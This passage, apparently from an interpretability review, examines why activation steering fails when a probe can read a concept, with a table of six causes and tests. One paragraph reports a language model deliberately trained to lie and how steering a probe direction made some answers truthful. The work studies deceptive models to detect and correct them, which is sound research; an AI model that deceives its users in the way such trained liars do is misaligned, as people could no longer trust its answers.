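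The logit lens is also not a trained probe, so it misses information in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Nadaf therefore tried two trained alternatives. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each coordinate, made the answer readable in one of 14 combinations. The paper doesn't explain why this test used 14 combinations instead of ten. A small nonlinear probe succeeded in five of the original ten.

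Three of the remaining five combinations are about the colors of objects, where the nonlinear probe was almost certain to fail. Nadaf required it to beat a control probe trained on shuffled labels by five percentage points. Because there are so few common colors, the control's top ten guesses already included the right one in 88% to 99% of cases. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether the activations contain an object's color. The other two combinations are better candidates for cases where the answer is absent until steering starts the computation.

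### Six causes of failure and how to separate them

When a concept is readable but steering fails, at least six causes are possible. The table lists them with the simplest tests first.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is too small | Increase the relative strength, using random vectors of equal length as a control | The intended effect appears before the text breaks down |
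| The site lies after the variable's use | Add vectors for the concept at earlier layers, at the same relative strength | Steering works early but not late |
| The direction is correlated but unread | Measure how later components respond to the vector, then try a mean difference or a transplant at the same site | Few components respond, and the alternatives work |
| Later layers compensate | Freeze the suspected components at their unsteered outputs | The effect returns |
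| The needed change depends on the input | Compare the average vector with one computed for each input | Only the separate vectors work |
| The concept is entangled with the task | Remove the part of the vector that changes the task computation, or hold that computation fixed | The harm disappears and the intended effect remains |

Two experiments show directly that steering strength matters. Shih and colleagues' function vectors worked only at many times their natural size. In a Qwen 2.5 14B model that Jayabahu trained to lie, the perfect probe's direction had no effect at a relative strength of 1.09, but at 2.18 it made 57% of answers truthful when the true bit was 1. At that strength the vector is larger than the original residual stream, so an effect that appears only there doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Insufficient strength is an unlikely explanation for Liu's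 results, since steering changed many answers without improving them.

Todd and colleagues found that the effect of function vectors drops sharply when they are added in late layers, which is direct evidence that a vector can be added too late to have much effect. Jayabahu's result at layer 40 suggests the same for concepts that a probe can read, but it has other possible explanations.

The clearest evidence of compensation comes from the Othello model, where the next layer undid an edit. In language models, most of the evidence is indirect and comes from self-repair after parts of the model are removed. Freezing later components in the robot model or in *Stories in Space* would test whether those components erased the shift.

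The evidence that later layers do not respond to some directions is strong but indirect. Jayabahu's two directions had very different effects when added at the same layer with similar strengths, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for decoding differed from the best directions for steering. Neither study measured which later components respond to each direction.

Some tasks logically require a change that depends on the input. To flip a hidden bit, a researcher has to add a vector when the bit is 0 and subtract it when the bit is 1, so no fixed vector can do both. Shih and colleagues' edits met this requirement because they depended on the current state. When a task doesn't logically require input-dependent changes, the results are mixed. Liu's nonlinear adjustment gave a small gain, while Xun's separate vectors for each case gave almost none.

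Entanglement has the least direct support as an explanation for failures like Liu's. In the closest test, Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a refusal component from a weak vector for unsafe answers. A similar test on the medical model would remove the part of the overthinking vector that lowers accuracy on questions the model already answers correctly, then check whether steering with the rest corrects any errors.
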